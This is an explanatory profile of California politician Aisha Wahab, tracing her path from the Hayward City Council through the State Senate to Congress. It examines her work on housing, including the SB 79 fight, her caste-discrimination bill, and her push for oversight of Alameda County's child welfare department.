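# Aisha Wahab: From the Hayward City Council to the California State Senate

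## What did Wahab do before holding office, and how did Wahab reach the Hayward City Council?

Aisha Wahab is a Democratic politician from Hayward, a city of about 160,000 people on the eastern side of San Francisco Bay. She spent four years on the city council and nearly four in the California State Senate, where she worked on housing, civil rights and child welfare and wrote bills on software that sets prices. She now sits in Congress. Her offices, in order:

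- December 11, 2018 to December 5, 2022: Hayward City Council, in an at-large seat, meaning one that the voters of the whole city fill
- December 15, 2020 to the end of 2021: mayor pro tempore of Hayward, the council member who stands in for the mayor
- December 5, 2022 to September 1, 2026: California State Senate, 10th district
- Since September 2, 2026: U.S. House of Representatives, California's 14th district

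A bill in California must pass several votes before it reaches the governor. A legislator, called the bill's author, introduces it in the Senate or the Assembly and guides it through the process. It goes first to a policy committee, a group of legislators who hear bills on one subject and can amend, pass or stop them. If the bill would cost the state money, it then goes to the chamber's Appropriations Committee, which can hold it back without a floor vote, so most members never have to take a position. If the bill clears committee, the whole chamber votes on it. The other chamber then repeats these steps, and if it changes the text, the first chamber must vote to accept the changes. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill. Authors often accept amendments to keep a bill from being stopped, so the final law may do much less than the original bill.

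### Work before office

Wahab earned a degree in political science from San José State University in 2010. During and after college, she worked as an account manager and business development director for several Bay Area startups. Accounts of her job titles differ slightly, and *Aisha Wahab* (Fost, 2019), a profile from California State University, East Bay, describes her as an environmental consultant and sales director when she lost her job. She had also interned for Jim Beall, a former state senator, according to San José Spotlight.

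Wahab was laid off in 2011. She considered law school but chose Cal State East Bay's one-year MBA, partly because, she told Fost, "I'm a relatively impatient person." She finished it in 2013. While studying, she filled in for a staff member on leave as a program coordinator at the university's Diversity and Inclusion Center and helped organize some of its first events for first-generation college students.

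Wahab then worked as an IT consultant. Fost describes the work as applying technology companies' products to public-sector use. Ballotpedia's *Aisha Wahab*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of American elections, also lists jobs as an IT manager and as a senior management analyst in finance. *Meet Aisha*, a page on her campaign site, Aisha Wahab for Congress, mentions large teams and multi-million-dollar contracts. None of the three sources names an employer, so it's hard to be more precise about her technology career. She kept her day job after winning office because the council seat didn't pay enough to replace it. She earned a doctorate in social work from the University of Southern California in 2024.

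Wahab also did a good deal of unpaid work. She chaired the Alameda County Human Relations Commission and sat on the boards of the nonprofits Abode Services, Tri-City Volunteers and the Afghan Coalition, according to USC Lusk Center's *Aisha Wahab*. She told San Jose Inside in 2019 that the layoff had given her time for this work. At the Afghan Coalition she met immigrants living with post-traumatic stress, depression and domestic violence, and she counts that experience among her reasons for running for office.

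The reason she gives most often is housing. In 2011, Wahab lost her job, her parents lost their business and the family lost its Fremont home to foreclosure, according to Daily Kos' *Foster care a city council seat and a run for Congress*, a March 2020 interview that originated with the nonprofit outlet Prism. Priced out of Fremont, they moved to Hayward. (San José Spotlight has the family already renting in Fremont before the move, which fits if some time passed after the foreclosure.) Wahab started going to Hayward council meetings on housing, safety and immigrant rights, and came away thinking that the members lacked vision and weren't dealing with housing properly. She told San Jose Inside that the big banks got a bailout while families like hers got foreclosures.

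The recession explains Wahab's platform better than the timing of her campaign, which came seven years after the layoff. During the 2018 race, she told KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, that she decided to run after organizing with people from the Women's March, the protest movement that began in January 2017.

### The 2018 council race

Seven candidates ran in November 2018, and Wahab came first with 15,949 votes, or 27.22%. Two seats were up for election, as City of Hayward's *New City Council to be sworn-in* (2018) confirms. Wahab finished ahead of two incumbents, but Sara Lamnin kept her seat by coming second, 777 votes behind, and only Marvin Peixoto lost a seat, with 10,197 votes in Ballotpedia's table. The usual summary, that Wahab beat two incumbents, is therefore correct about the order of finish but suggests a bigger upset than the one that happened. Fost calls the contest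 a ranked-choice election, which appears to be a mistake, since the published results show a single count with no transfers between candidates.

It was still an unusual win. In Oakland Magazine's *Aisha Wahab Makes History*, Kevin Dowling, a former councilmember who managed the mayor's campaign that year, says winners in Hayward normally had the backing of the police and fire unions, the mobile home associations and the chamber of commerce. None of these groups endorsed Wahab. The Democratic Party backed her, although the race was nonpartisan, and so did Our Revolution, the political organization tied to Senator Bernie Sanders. She hired no political consultants. She and her volunteers went door to door and met a fair amount of anti-Muslim abuse.

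Money also helped. By the middle of 2018 Wahab had raised $42,000, much of it from Afghan American contacts in Fremont, and Dowling doubted that the party and the unions would have taken her seriously without it. The election's timing helped as well. A 2016 ballot measure had moved Hayward's elections from June to November, when more people vote, and in 2018 the city recorded its highest number of votes ever. Dowling thought the electorate had become younger and more progressive. This is an insider's impression, not an analysis of the returns, but a 31-year-old renter running on affordable housing and tenant protections was well placed to gain from such a change.

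### Was Wahab the first?

Wahab's campaign says that her 2018 election made her the first Afghan American woman to win public office in the United States. Some newsrooms have repeated the claim without qualification, as in KTVU's *State Senator Aisha Wahab is 1st Afghan American woman elected to office*.

But on the same day, New Hampshire voters elected Safiya Wazir, who is also Afghan American, to the state's House of Representatives. Fost, San Jose Inside and Oakland Magazine all say that the two women share the distinction. JoinCalifornia's *Aisha Wahab*, an entry in a database of California elections, calls Wahab "one of the first" and also names Wazir. The Oakland Magazine piece shows how the shorter claim spreads, because the line under its headline calls Wahab the first and the correction comes two paragraphs later, in parentheses.

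The evidence is thin even for the claim that the two were first together, and the record supports little more than calling Wahab "one of the first two known." The morning after Wahab's swearing-in, KTVU's *Millennial Afghan-American councilwoman in California makes history* said only that the two were "believed to be" the first, since no official body tracks Afghan American officeholders. Wahab relied on word of mouth in a small community: "If another Afghan woman won, we'd know about it."

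### The council term

A Hayward council member has one of seven votes, so city records show which measures Wahab supported more clearly than they show her effect on the outcome. Two of the largest measures of her term, for example, passed unanimously.

On March 5, 2019, three months after Wahab took office, the council voted 7–0 to extend "just-cause" eviction protection, which lets a landlord evict only for a reason on a fixed list, such as unpaid rent, serious damage or the owner's wish to move in. City of Hayward's *Hayward City Council votes to immediately enact just-cause eviction protections for tenants* (2019) reports that the vote raised the number of homes covered from about 14,900 to 22,237. The council made it an urgency measure because members feared that some landlords would evict tenants before new rent rules arrived.

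Those rules came that summer and gave tenants facing a rent increase of more than 5% in a year the right to mediation and then to binding arbitration, in which the landlord has to justify the increase. Until the ordinance took effect on July 25, an emergency measure held increases to 5%, according to City of Hayward's *Hayward caps rent hikes at five percent* (2019). The new right covered far fewer homes than the eviction rule. It applied to multi-unit buildings from before 1979 but not to single-family homes or condominiums, according to City of Hayward's *Hayward to limit rent increases in overhaul of Residential Rent Stabilization Ordinance* (2019). State law requires the exemption for single-family homes, and Wahab later tried to change the state's limits on rent control as a state senator. In July 2020 the council added relocation payments for tenants evicted through no fault of their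 own.

The other unanimous vote was on the minimum wage. In February 2020 the council gave first approval to a $15 minimum from July 1 at employers with 26 or more workers, ahead of the state's schedule, according to City of Hayward's *Hayward minimum wage measure puts City on fast track* (2020). The pandemic had begun by the final vote on April 14, when the council passed an ordinance that delayed the increase six months, to January 1, 2021, according to City of Hayward's *City Council lifts Hayward minimum wage*.

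Wahab's campaign also says that she championed a down-payment assistance program. Hayward's program offers low-income, first-time buyers loans of up to $300,000, and the city takes a share of any rise in the home's value instead of ordinary interest. City of Hayward's *Provide creative financing to help more buyers get unrestricted-deed properties* gives the budget as $2 million in federal pandemic recovery money. That money became available in 2021, so the idea may well date from Wahab's time on the council. But the agreement to give the money to the city's housing authority appears on a June 4 council agenda from City of Hayward (2024), eighteen months after she left.

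The campaign credits Wahab with leading through "the nation's first free testing site" for COVID-19, but that claim is too broad. The Hayward Fire Department opened the site with a private laboratory on March 23, 2020. It could handle 350 tests a day and tested people regardless of where they lived or their immigration status. The city makes a narrower claim in the title of its account, *Nation's first city-initiated, no-fee COVID-19 Testing Site opens in Hayward* (City of Hayward, 2021). On opening day, the local news site SFist (2020) reported that other testing sites had been appearing around the Bay Area for ten days, but it believed Hayward's was the first to be free and fully open without a doctor's referral.

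Wahab didn't always win the council's support. Her proposal for a "Diversity Day" parade failed in 2019, and she told Prism that she regularly voted against projects when she couldn't see where the money would come from. After the council's lawyers or colleagues kept her out of a closed-session decision on a nonprofit she had worked with, she asked on Facebook why members could still vote on housing projects whose backers had donated to them. These disputes don't seem to have hurt her standing much. On December 15, 2020, her colleagues elected her mayor pro tempore for the following year (City of Hayward, *Andrews elected, Mendall steps down and Wahab chosen vice mayor*, 2021).

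### The homelessness figure

Wahab's campaign lists "reducing homelessness by 22% in three years" among her results on the council. That matches the counts in the *Hayward 2022 Point In Time Count Unsheltered & Sheltered Report* (2022) from EveryOne Home, the organization that publishes Alameda County's counts. The report shows 487 homeless people in Hayward in 2019 and 381 in 2022. Across the county, the total rose 22% over the same three years, according to EveryOne Home's *Point-in-Time Count*.

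It is unclear how much we can conclude from the number, because each count covers a single night and the totals vary a lot. The totals below come from EveryOne Home up to 2022, and the last two come from the City of Hayward's *Latest count shows 21 percent decline in people experiencing homelessness in Hayward* (2026).

| Year | Homeless people counted in Hayward | Change from previous count |
|---|---|---|
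| 2017 | 397 | |
| 2019 | 487 | +23% |
| 2022 | 381 | −22% |
| 2024 | 512 | +34% |
| 2026 | 404 | −21% |

Measured from 2017 instead of 2019, the fall to 2022 is 4%. By 2024 the whole gain had gone. (The city at first announced a rise of 114 people, or 30%, for that year, and later used the higher total in the table.)

The fall between 2019 and 2022 was also entirely among people sleeping outside shelters. The number in cars, vans and RVs dropped from 185 to 74, while the number in tents rose from 60 to 108. A one-night count can't show how many of the people in vehicles found housing and how many drove to another town. The City of Hayward's *Point-in-Time Count affirms Hayward's progress moving people from streets into housing* (2022) says that 206 people did move into permanent homes from the city's Navigation Center, a shelter with housing services that opened in November 2019, and from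 a converted motel paid for with federal emergency money.

That is a real achievement for the city, and Wahab was on the council at the time, but it's harder to credit her with it. When the count rose again, City of Hayward's *Hayward showing progress in sheltering of people experiencing homelessness* (2024) described overall numbers as "beyond any one city's direct control." That's a fair point, and it also applies to the years when the numbers fell.

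### The first run for Congress

Wahab announced a run for the U.S. House in April 2019, about four months after taking office. Eric Swalwell, who held the local seat, was seeking the Democratic nomination for president, and Wahab told Prism that she hadn't planned to run but saw a once-in-a-lifetime opening. Her platform included free college and Medicare for All, the proposal for a single government health insurer, and she told San Jose Inside that corporations shouldn't own single-family homes or condominiums.

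The opening lasted three months, until Swalwell left the presidential race on July 8 and said he would seek re-election to the House, as KQED's *Eric Swalwell Ends Short-Lived Presidential Bid, Will Seek Reelection to Congress* (2019) reported. Three weeks later Wahab suspended her campaign. Publicly she said she wanted to focus on Hayward, according to *Ashia Wahab suspends campaign* (2019) in The Pioneer, Cal State East Bay's student newspaper, but she told Prism that Swalwell's ability to move his presidential funds into his House campaign was "a huge factor." Her campaign had raised $69,116 and spent all of it. Swalwell won the March 2020 primary with 59% of the vote and kept the seat that November.

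## How did Wahab win a State Senate seat, and which posts followed?

A State Senate seat opened for Wahab in 2022, when Bob Wieckowski, the Democrat who had represented California's 10th District since 2014, reached his term limit. The district runs down the eastern side of San Francisco Bay from Hayward through Union City, Newark and Fremont, then around the southern end through Milpitas to Santa Clara and Sunnyvale. It also includes part of San José. Each of the state's 40 senators represents about a million people, roughly six times the population of Hayward, so most voters in the district had never seen Wahab's name on a ballot.

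The area is also heavily Democratic. In early 2020, before redistricting changed its boundaries, the 10th District's registered voters were 51% Democrats and less than 14% Republicans. The top two candidates in a California primary advance to the general election whatever their party, so in a district like this one, two Democrats often face each other in November.

### The race against Lily Mei

Six candidates ran in the June primary. Lily Mei, the mayor of Fremont, came first, and Wahab came second.

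| Candidate | June 2022 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Aisha Wahab (Democrat) | 42,731 (30.0%) | 114,997 (53.7%) |
| Lily Mei (Democrat) | 47,149 (33.1%) | 99,011 (46.3%) |
| Paul Pimentel (Republican) | 30,742 (21.6%) | |
| Three other Democrats | 21,747 (15.3%) | |

Wahab trailed Mei by 4,418 votes in the June primary and beat her by 15,986 in November. More than a third of primary voters had backed someone who didn't advance, and about 72,000 more people voted in November than in June. We can't tell from the totals how either group split. Mei was the more moderate candidate and had an obvious appeal to Pimentel's Republicans, so Wahab probably did well among people who had skipped the primary. That would fit her 2018 council race, when she also gained from a large November electorate.

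The two Democrats differed more in which wing of the party they belonged to than in their party program. Wahab ran as a progressive on the housing shortage and stagnant wages, and her council record included eviction limits and rent arbitration. After the election, she named affordable housing, public safety and small businesses as her priorities, according to *Hayward city council member Aisha Wahab becomes 1st Muslim, Afghan American elected* (Hassan, 2022).

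In 2018, Wahab had won without support from any of the groups that usually decide Hayward elections. In the Senate race, Wieckowski endorsed her as his successor, and she also had the backing of Attorney General Rob Bonta, State Treasurer Fiona Ma, Planned Parenthood, the Sierra Club and several labor groups. Other endorsements came from Assemblymember Alex Lee, whose district overlapped with the Senate district, and Ann Ravel, a former chair of the Federal Election Commission. Wahab had faced abuse before, and she told Hassan that she received racist and Islamophobic attacks during this campaign, including rape and death threats.

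The win made her the first Muslim and the first Afghan American elected to the California State Senate. This claim is much easier to check than the one about her council seat, because the Senate is a single chamber with a complete list of members.

### Posts in the Senate

Wahab joined the Senate on December 5, 2022, and was chairing a committee within about two months. The President pro Tempore, who leads the California Senate, announces the leadership team and committee assignments. The Senate Rules Committee, which the President pro Tempore also chairs, then ratifies the committee assignments.

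Wahab most likely became chair of the Public Safety Committee in January 2023, during her first session. The California Senate's official list, *Senate's committee membership assignments for the 2023-24 California Legislative session*, names her as chair but is undated. Senator Scott Wilk announced in The Signal (2023) that February that he had joined the Judiciary Committee the month before, which suggests that the leadership assigned committee seats in January. California Local's *Senator Aisha Wahab*, a directory entry written in mid-February, already lists her as chair.

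| Period | Leadership posts and chairs | Other main committees |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Chair of Public Safety | Appropriations; Business, Professions and Economic Development; Health; Housing; Human Services; Transportation |
| From February 2024 | Assistant majority leader; chair of Public Safety; chair of Budget Subcommittee 5 | Appropriations; Budget; Housing; Judiciary; Local Government |
| From January 2025 | Assistant majority leader; chair of Housing | Appropriations; Budget; Energy, Utilities and Communications; Governmental Organization; Insurance; Judiciary |
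| From February 1, 2026 | Assistant majority leader; chair of Business, Professions and Economic Development | Appropriations; Energy, Utilities and Communications; Governmental Organization; Judiciary |

The 2024 row comes from Capitol Weekly's *New Senate leader announces leadership team, committee membership for 2024* (2024), which reprints the announcement by Mike McGuire, then the new President pro Tempore. A matching notice in *Press Releases*, from Senator Aisha Wahab's office, adds that she "remains Chair of Public Safety," so she held that post continuously through 2023 and 2024.

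The source for the 2025 row, the California Senate's *Senate Leader McGuire Announces Leadership Team, Committee Membership for 2025-26 Legislative Session* (2024), is misdated January 3, 2024. The intended date is almost certainly January 3, 2025, because McGuire wasn't yet the Senate's leader on the printed date, and the list includes people such as Jesse Arreguín who didn't enter the Senate until after the November 2024 election. Using the printed date would have Wahab chairing Housing a year too early, when she was still chairing Public Safety.

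Directory sites cause a similar problem because many record one session and aren't updated afterward. California Local's entry lists Business, Professions and Economic Development among Wahab's committees. She was an ordinary member of that committee in 2023 and became its chair in 2026.

An assistant majority leader helps the majority leader manage the party's business on the Senate floor. Wahab was one of two assistant majority leaders in each of the three years. The other in 2024 and 2025 was Angelique Ashby. In the December 2025 reshuffle, Ashby became majority leader and gave up the chair of the Business, Professions and Economic Development Committee, which went to Wahab.

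### What a chair can do to a bill

A committee chair has one vote, like every other member. Most of the chair's influence comes before the vote.

The chair schedules hearings, and a bill that isn't heard before the Legislature's deadline for committee action usually goes no further that year. The committee's staff, who work under the chair, write the analysis that members read before the hearing and negotiate changes with the bill's author. An author who refuses the changes goes into the hearing with the chair recommending a "no" vote, so a chair can often reshape a bill without defeating it.

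The chair's own vote also counts for more on a smaller committee. A bill needs votes from a majority of all the members, so an absence or abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Public Safety had five members while Wahab chaired it, four Democrats and one Republican, and a bill needed three votes to pass. A Republican's bill therefore needed at least two Democratic votes. Housing had ten members in 2025 and Business, Professions and Economic Development had eleven in 2026, so both required six votes.

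Members can also overrule a chair. The Housing Committee did so in April 2025, when it passed SB 79, a bill to allow apartment buildings near transit stations, over Wahab's opposition.

The committees that Wahab chaired handled quite different matters:

- **Public Safety** hears bills that create crimes, change sentences or alter the rules for police and courts in criminal cases.
- **Budget Subcommittee 5** covers spending on corrections, public safety, the courts, labor and transportation. It doesn't hear ordinary bills. Its members go through the governor's proposed spending and recommend changes to the full Budget Committee.
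- **Housing** deals with construction, zoning rules for homes, state housing programs and homelessness. Bills about leases and evictions usually go to Judiciary, where Wahab had a seat from 2024.
- **Business, Professions and Economic Development** oversees the state boards that license workers such as doctors, contractors and barbers, and decides whether to renew those boards when their legal authority is about to run out.

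Public Safety is probably the riskiest of these for a politician, since a vote against a tougher sentence is easy to attack. In July 2023, the Assembly's equivalent committee drew intense criticism for stalling a bill to raise penalties for child sex trafficking. Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas replaced the committee's chair, Reggie Jones-Sawyer, later that year, according to Piedmont Exedra's *CA Legislature shake-up on public safety*. The Senate's leader could likewise replace Wahab as chair.

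Appropriations was the only committee Wahab sat on for her whole time in the Senate. She never chaired it, but she had one of its seven votes. The committee puts bills above a set cost on a "suspense file" and decides them in bulk at a single hearing, with no testimony and little explanation. The seat was probably as important to her influence in Sacramento as some of the committees she chaired, although it left much less of a public record.

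### Why did Wahab lose Housing?

On December 23, 2025, Monique Limón, who had recently succeeded McGuire as President pro Tempore, announced her own assignments in the California Senate's *Senate Leader Limón Announces Leadership and Committee Membership Appointments* (2025). She made Arreguín chair of Housing from February 1, 2026, after Wahab had held the post for about thirteen months. Arreguín had already replaced Wahab as chair of Public Safety in 2025, and now chaired both committees.

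Limón gave no reason in the announcement. The change may be connected to SB 79, since Wahab had spent much of the year at odds with the Democrats who wanted to build more housing faster. She also left the committee altogether after three years as a member, which is slightly stronger evidence of a connection than the loss of the chair.

But Wahab may have lost the Housing chair because a new leader was changing most committee chairs. Of the 23 standing committees on both the January and December 2025 Senate lists, 13 had a different chair in December, including Appropriations, Budget, Health and Energy. The Housing chair also changed every year in this period, from Scott Wiener in 2023 to Nancy Skinner in 2024, then to Wahab and then to Arreguín. Wahab kept her leadership post and received another committee to chair, which would be unusual if the leader were punishing her. SB 79 may still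 have been a factor, but the evidence for that is only circumstantial.

She lost some other seats in the same reshuffle, including her Budget seat. Limón also created a committee on privacy, digital technologies and consumer protection. Wahab was writing bills on pricing software and would have been an obvious choice for it, but she didn't get a seat. She became vice chair of a special committee on the Olympics and the World Cup.

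### The move to Congress

Wahab held her last chair for only seven months. On January 24, 2026, she announced a second run for the U.S. House. Both times, she sought Eric Swalwell's seat while he was running for higher office. Her first campaign ended in 2019 when Swalwell returned to the House race. In 2026 he dropped out of the governor's race too, but he then resigned from Congress on April 14.

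That produced two overlapping elections for the same seat, a regular one for the term that begins in January 2027 and a special one for the last few months of Swalwell's term. State Democratic leaders hoped to avoid a runoff in the special election by having Wieckowski serve as a caretaker. He said he would run only if all the major candidates endorsed him. Wahab, whom he had endorsed four years earlier, declined and entered the race herself.

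Her main opponent was Melissa Hernandez, a fellow Democrat and a former mayor of Dublin, a city east of Hayward. The congressional district includes Hayward but also inland cities such as Pleasanton and Livermore, which Wahab hadn't represented. The California Democratic Party, the Congressional Progressive Caucus and the state branch of the Service Employees International Union supported Wahab. On June 2 she led a field of nine in the regular primary with 38.3% to Hernandez's 17.2%. Two weeks later she took 42.8% in the first round of the special election, short of the majority needed to win outright.

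Wahab won the August 18 runoff with about 53% of the vote, a far slimmer margin than in June (Barmann, 2026, *Aisha Wahab Wins Special Election to Finish Swalwell's Term*). Her share rose ten points from the first round, but the gap narrowed because Hernandez gained far more once the other candidates were out. Some of those candidates' supporters were Republicans choosing between two Democrats.

Two super PACs affiliated with AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobbying group, also spent more than $5 million supporting Hernandez in the runoff. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidate.) It's hard to know how many votes this moved, since the race would have tightened anyway with only two candidates left. Hernandez's own campaign had outraised Wahab's by nearly $900,000 by the start of November, according to Strzemp (2026), in *Hernandez outraises,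 outspends Wahab in bid for Congressional District 14*.

Wahab stayed in the State Senate until the legislative session ended, resigned on September 1 and took the House oath the next day. Her certificate of election hadn't reached Washington, so Representative Zoe Lofgren asked the House for unanimous consent to go ahead without it, and nobody objected, according to the Congressional Record's *Swearing in of the Honorable Aisha Wahab* (2026). In her first speech, Wahab talked mostly about the American Dream, her own life and the need to get past party divisions. She also mentioned that Republicans and Democrats both struggle with the cost of housing and other necessities. She is the first Afghan American to serve in Congress, as Clark (2026) noted in *Capitol Lens*.

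The two candidates faced each other for the last time on November 3. Wahab was well ahead in the early count, according to KQED's *Wahab Well Ahead of Hernandez in East Bay Congressional Race* (2026), and declared victory the next day. *Wahab claims victory in CD 14 race* (Strzemp, 2026) reported that Hernandez wasn't ready to concede while Alameda County was still counting, but by November 6 KTVU had called the race for Wahab. The final margin isn't official yet because the state isn't due to certify the results until the second week of December.

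The win gives Wahab a full two-year term starting in January 2027. The Clerk of the House listed no committee assignments for her when she took her seat in September. Her State Senate seat has been empty since she left. Scott Sakakihara, the Democrat who won it in November, takes office on December 7.

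## What did Wahab try to change in housing, civil rights and child welfare?

Wahab's 2022 campaign had two main themes, housing costs and stagnant wages, but she did far more on housing once she reached the Senate. Office of Senator Aisha Wahab's *Taking on the Crisis* (2025), a press release on a "pro-affordability package," lists fourteen bills. Five are about housing and only one is about pay, Senate Bill (SB) 261, which helps workers collect what they are owed after a wage theft ruling. The rest cover utility bills, rents in assisted-living homes, insurance for surrogate mothers and, in SB 259 and SB 384, software that sets prices. A few have little to do with affordability, such as a ban on devices that jam phone signals.

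Wahab also spent much of her time in office on caste discrimination and on how Alameda County runs its child welfare department and spends its money, although neither issue was among the priorities she named in 2022.

### Rent control and evictions

In 2023, Wahab introduced her first big housing bill, SB 466, which would have let cities extend rent control to more homes. It would have changed the Costa–Hawkins Rental Housing Act, a 1995 state law that limits local rent control. Because that law exempts single-family homes, condominiums and newer buildings, Hayward's 2019 rent rules had left out many homes. The bill failed to advance.

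Economists disagree about whether this would have helped. CalMatters (2025) reports that some studies found rent control in San Francisco reduced the supply of rentals, while other economists say tenants at risk of losing their homes still need it. Both could be right, since a cap helps current tenants but may leave fewer apartments for future ones.

In 2025 Wahab took a less direct approach with SB 262, a bill to help cities with rent caps compete for state housing and planning grants. Some members of the Housing Committee pointed out that the grants were for building homes, but voted for the bill.

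With SB 436, from the same year, Wahab tried to stop evictions over unpaid rent if the tenant paid it back. A California tenant who falls behind gets a three-day notice to pay or leave, and once it runs out, the landlord can refuse the money and go to court. Wahab's office argued that the bill would also save landlords court fees. The bill had until June 6, 2025, to pass the Senate, and it is unclear what happened to it after that.

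She had more success with bills that didn't restrict landlords. In 2023 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 555, which her office says made California the first state to explore long-term affordable housing with state support. Parts of another bill, SB 681, became law through the 2025 budget, according to the Non-Profit Housing Association of Northern California's *It's a Wrap*. One part brought more school-owned land under the Surplus Land Act, which gives affordable housing developers an early chance to acquire unused public land. Another limited appeals against new housing to the Coastal Commission, the state agency that regulates coastal development.

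That last change makes building easier, as does SB 625, her bill to speed up rebuilding homes after wildfires and other disasters. Wahab was willing to loosen some rules for builders, which is easy to miss in accounts of her best-known housing fight.

### The fight over SB 79

Scott Wiener, a Democratic senator from San Francisco, had been trying since 2018 to let developers build apartments near transit stations even where local zoning allows only houses. The "Yes In My Backyard" (YIMBY) movement, which blames California's high rents on a shortage of homes, supported his 2025 attempt, SB 79. The bill went first to Wahab's Housing Committee.

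The state estimates that California needs 2.5 million new homes by 2030. Supporters of SB 79 argue that even expensive new apartments help, because the people who move into them stop competing for older ones. CalMatters (2025), in a report on the bill's second hearing, noted that most studies have found that new market-rate housing lowers rents in the neighborhood and tends to ease displacement. Wiener also argued that nobody can build affordable apartments on land reserved for houses, according to the transcript in CalMatters Digital Democracy's *Senate Standing Committee on Housing* (2025).

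Wahab agreed that California needs more housing at all income levels. But she told CalMatters that rents still hadn't fallen after the state had spent years making it easier to build. She thought SB 79 gave developers something valuable, and that they should have to include homes for low-income tenants in return. She also complained about new buildings with "zero parking," where she didn't think people wanted to stay and raise families.

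Her point about rents is weak evidence against building more, because she also said that construction was far behind the state's goals, and such a shortfall would have kept rents high even if the YIMBYs were right. Her argument about who benefits is stronger, since a new apartment can still be far too expensive for a low-income family after a modest fall in rents. Parking is a harder trade-off. Opponents of the bill pointed out that many low-income people need a car because transit doesn't reach their jobs, but parking also takes up land and adds to the cost of each apartment.

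The hearing on April 22, 2025, was unusually tense. Wiener complained that the committee staff's analysis listed endless faults and offered no amendments except to delete the bill. Wahab said that Wiener had been unwilling to address her concerns and that the lack of an affordability requirement was a "non-starter." The committee then passed SB 79 by 6–2 over her objections, with exactly the six votes it needed. The same day, it killed another Wiener bill she opposed, SB 677, which would have made it easier to split single-family lots.

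Committees rarely overrule their chairs, but a week later a second committee did so on SB 79. The Local Government Committee passed the bill 4–3, although its chair, María Elena Durazo, had urged a "no" vote.

Wiener kept narrowing the bill. In May he dropped ordinary bus stops and kept rail and rapid bus stations, according to Streetsblog California's *Wiener's Controversial Legislation to Upzone Near Transit Keeps Moving* (2025). By the Senate vote on June 3, he had also added a requirement that new rental buildings with more than ten homes reserve 5% of them for very-low-income tenants or 10% for low-income tenants.

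Wahab was one of four Democrats who still voted against the bill. She called it a "handout to developers" because it lacked tenant displacement protections and guarantees of union labor, according to Mass Transit's *Senate passes bill to allow housing up to seven stories near public transit* (2025). It passed 21–13, again with no votes to spare.

The bill changed more in the Assembly. It went through 13 rounds of amendments in all, according to LAist's *SB79 heads to Newsom. Bill allows for denser housing around transit hubs*, and the final text at least partly addressed several of Wahab's objections.

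| Wahab's objection | What the final law does |
|---|---|
| Too few affordable homes | Developers must set aside at least 7% of homes for lower-income residents |
| No guarantee of union labor | Developers must hire union workers in some cases |
| Too little protection for tenants | Developers must replace any rent-controlled homes they demolish, and lower-income neighborhoods have until at least 2032 before the rules apply |
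| Less local control | Cities already planning large numbers of apartments near transit can keep their own plans |

On September 12 Wahab was the second senator to speak in favor of the bill, and she voted for it. LegiScan's *CA SB79* (2025) records that it passed 21–8, so it would have failed without her vote or that of any other supporter. Wahab wasn't among the 21 senators who voted yes in June, so at least one of them did not vote yes in September. Newsom signed the bill on October 10.

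The affordable share had hardly changed since June, so the labor and tenant terms probably did more to change her mind. None of the main concessions that LAist describes concerns parking. It's also unclear how much Wahab influenced the concessions. The construction unions had their own objections, which they dropped once they got the labor terms. A coalition of other critics had asked for protections for existing rental buildings, according to Streetsblog California's *Wiener's Legislation to Upzone Near Transit Barely Clears the Senate* (2025). As chair, Wahab made the first hearing much riskier for the bill, but Wiener needed votes from many people.

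The law applies in eight counties, including Alameda and Santa Clara, the two that Wahab's district covered, but it may not change them quickly. Mott Smith, a developer, told LAist that his "wild guess" was that the law would lead to 20 to 30 projects statewide in the first five years, because land near stations is expensive and hard to assemble.

### Caste discrimination

In March 2023 Wahab introduced SB 403, a bill to ban discrimination based on caste, a system of inherited social rank found mainly in South Asia and in communities with roots there. In its final form, the bill would have added caste to the definition of ancestry in several state civil rights laws. The Senate passed it 34–1 in May and the Assembly passed it 50–3 in August.

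California already banned discrimination by ancestry, so the argument was largely about whether the law needed to name caste. Supporters said an explicit ban would make people more aware of caste bias. A manager who has never heard of caste is unlikely to recognize a complaint about it.

Opponents, including several Indian American organizations, said the bill unfairly targeted Hindus, because people most often associate the caste system with Hinduism. The bill's wording didn't single out a religion, and Wahab's office said that caste discrimination "persists across multiple communities in California." But neutral wording doesn't fully answer the objection, because opponents were worried about how employers and neighbors would see Hindus after the state passed such a law.

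Newsom vetoed the bill on October 7, 2023, saying that existing law already prohibits caste discrimination. This gave supporters a public statement of the governor's position, but a veto message doesn't bind a court. A worker who sues over caste may still have to persuade a judge that "ancestry" includes it, a question SB 403 would have settled. After the veto, Wahab said the bill had "shined a light on a long-hidden form of discrimination."

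Wahab also faced four recall attempts, none of which collected enough voters' signatures to force an election on whether to remove her. A Republican-backed recall committee formed in early May 2023, before the full Senate had voted on SB 403.

### Alameda County's child welfare department

Wahab's work on child welfare relied mostly on oversight. In April 2024 she asked the Joint Legislative Audit Committee, which decides what the State Auditor investigates, to approve an audit of Alameda County's Department of Children and Family Services. She cited years of problems, especially for foster youth with complex needs. She also cited the 2022 death of Sophia Mason, an eight-year-old from Hayward, after social workers had reportedly missed repeated warnings of abuse.

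The committee agreed, and the auditor published the results in September 2025. The department didn't consistently start or finish investigations of abuse and neglect on time. It also didn't always get foster youth timely physical and mental health care or keep them in touch with their families. At a news conference the next month, Wahab called the department's record "decades of failure."

In December 2025, Wahab's office set up a task force to follow up on the audit, because auditors can recommend changes but can't make a county carry them out. Wahab chaired the task force, and its members included state legislators, representatives of the county supervisors and outside experts. It first met on January 30, 2026. At a meeting in February, someone from the auditor's office said that the county had reported making fixes but hadn't documented them.

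Wahab then urged the California Department of Social Services, which supervises county child welfare systems, to visit the county and check for itself. The state agency did so on March 26, and its findings were more specific than the auditor's:

- In a sample of reports that the county had closed without an investigation, more than two-thirds had a missing or incomplete risk assessment.
- In another sample, the response time that the assessment recommended didn't match the one in the state's records in about 70% of cases. Most often, staff had changed an immediate response to a ten-day one without recording a reason.
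- A report passed through an average of six or more employees before anyone investigated it.

The agency attributed much of this to a staff shortage, with high turnover and heavy caseloads in the emergency unit. That suggests better rules alone won't fix the department. On July 16 the agency told the county that the findings justified state intervention and monitoring, and ordered a corrective plan to be in place by October 1.

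This is probably the clearest case of Wahab's persistence changing what happened. She requested the audit, and when the county said it was fixing the problems, she pressed for evidence and then for a state visit. But the county was also under pressure from a civil lawsuit over Sophia Mason's death. It settled the suit in August 2026, when it also released an independent investigation with 25 recommendations, according to Alameda County Board of Supervisors, District 5's *Media and Statements*. It's too early to know whether children in the county are safer.

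### The county supervisors' discretionary funds

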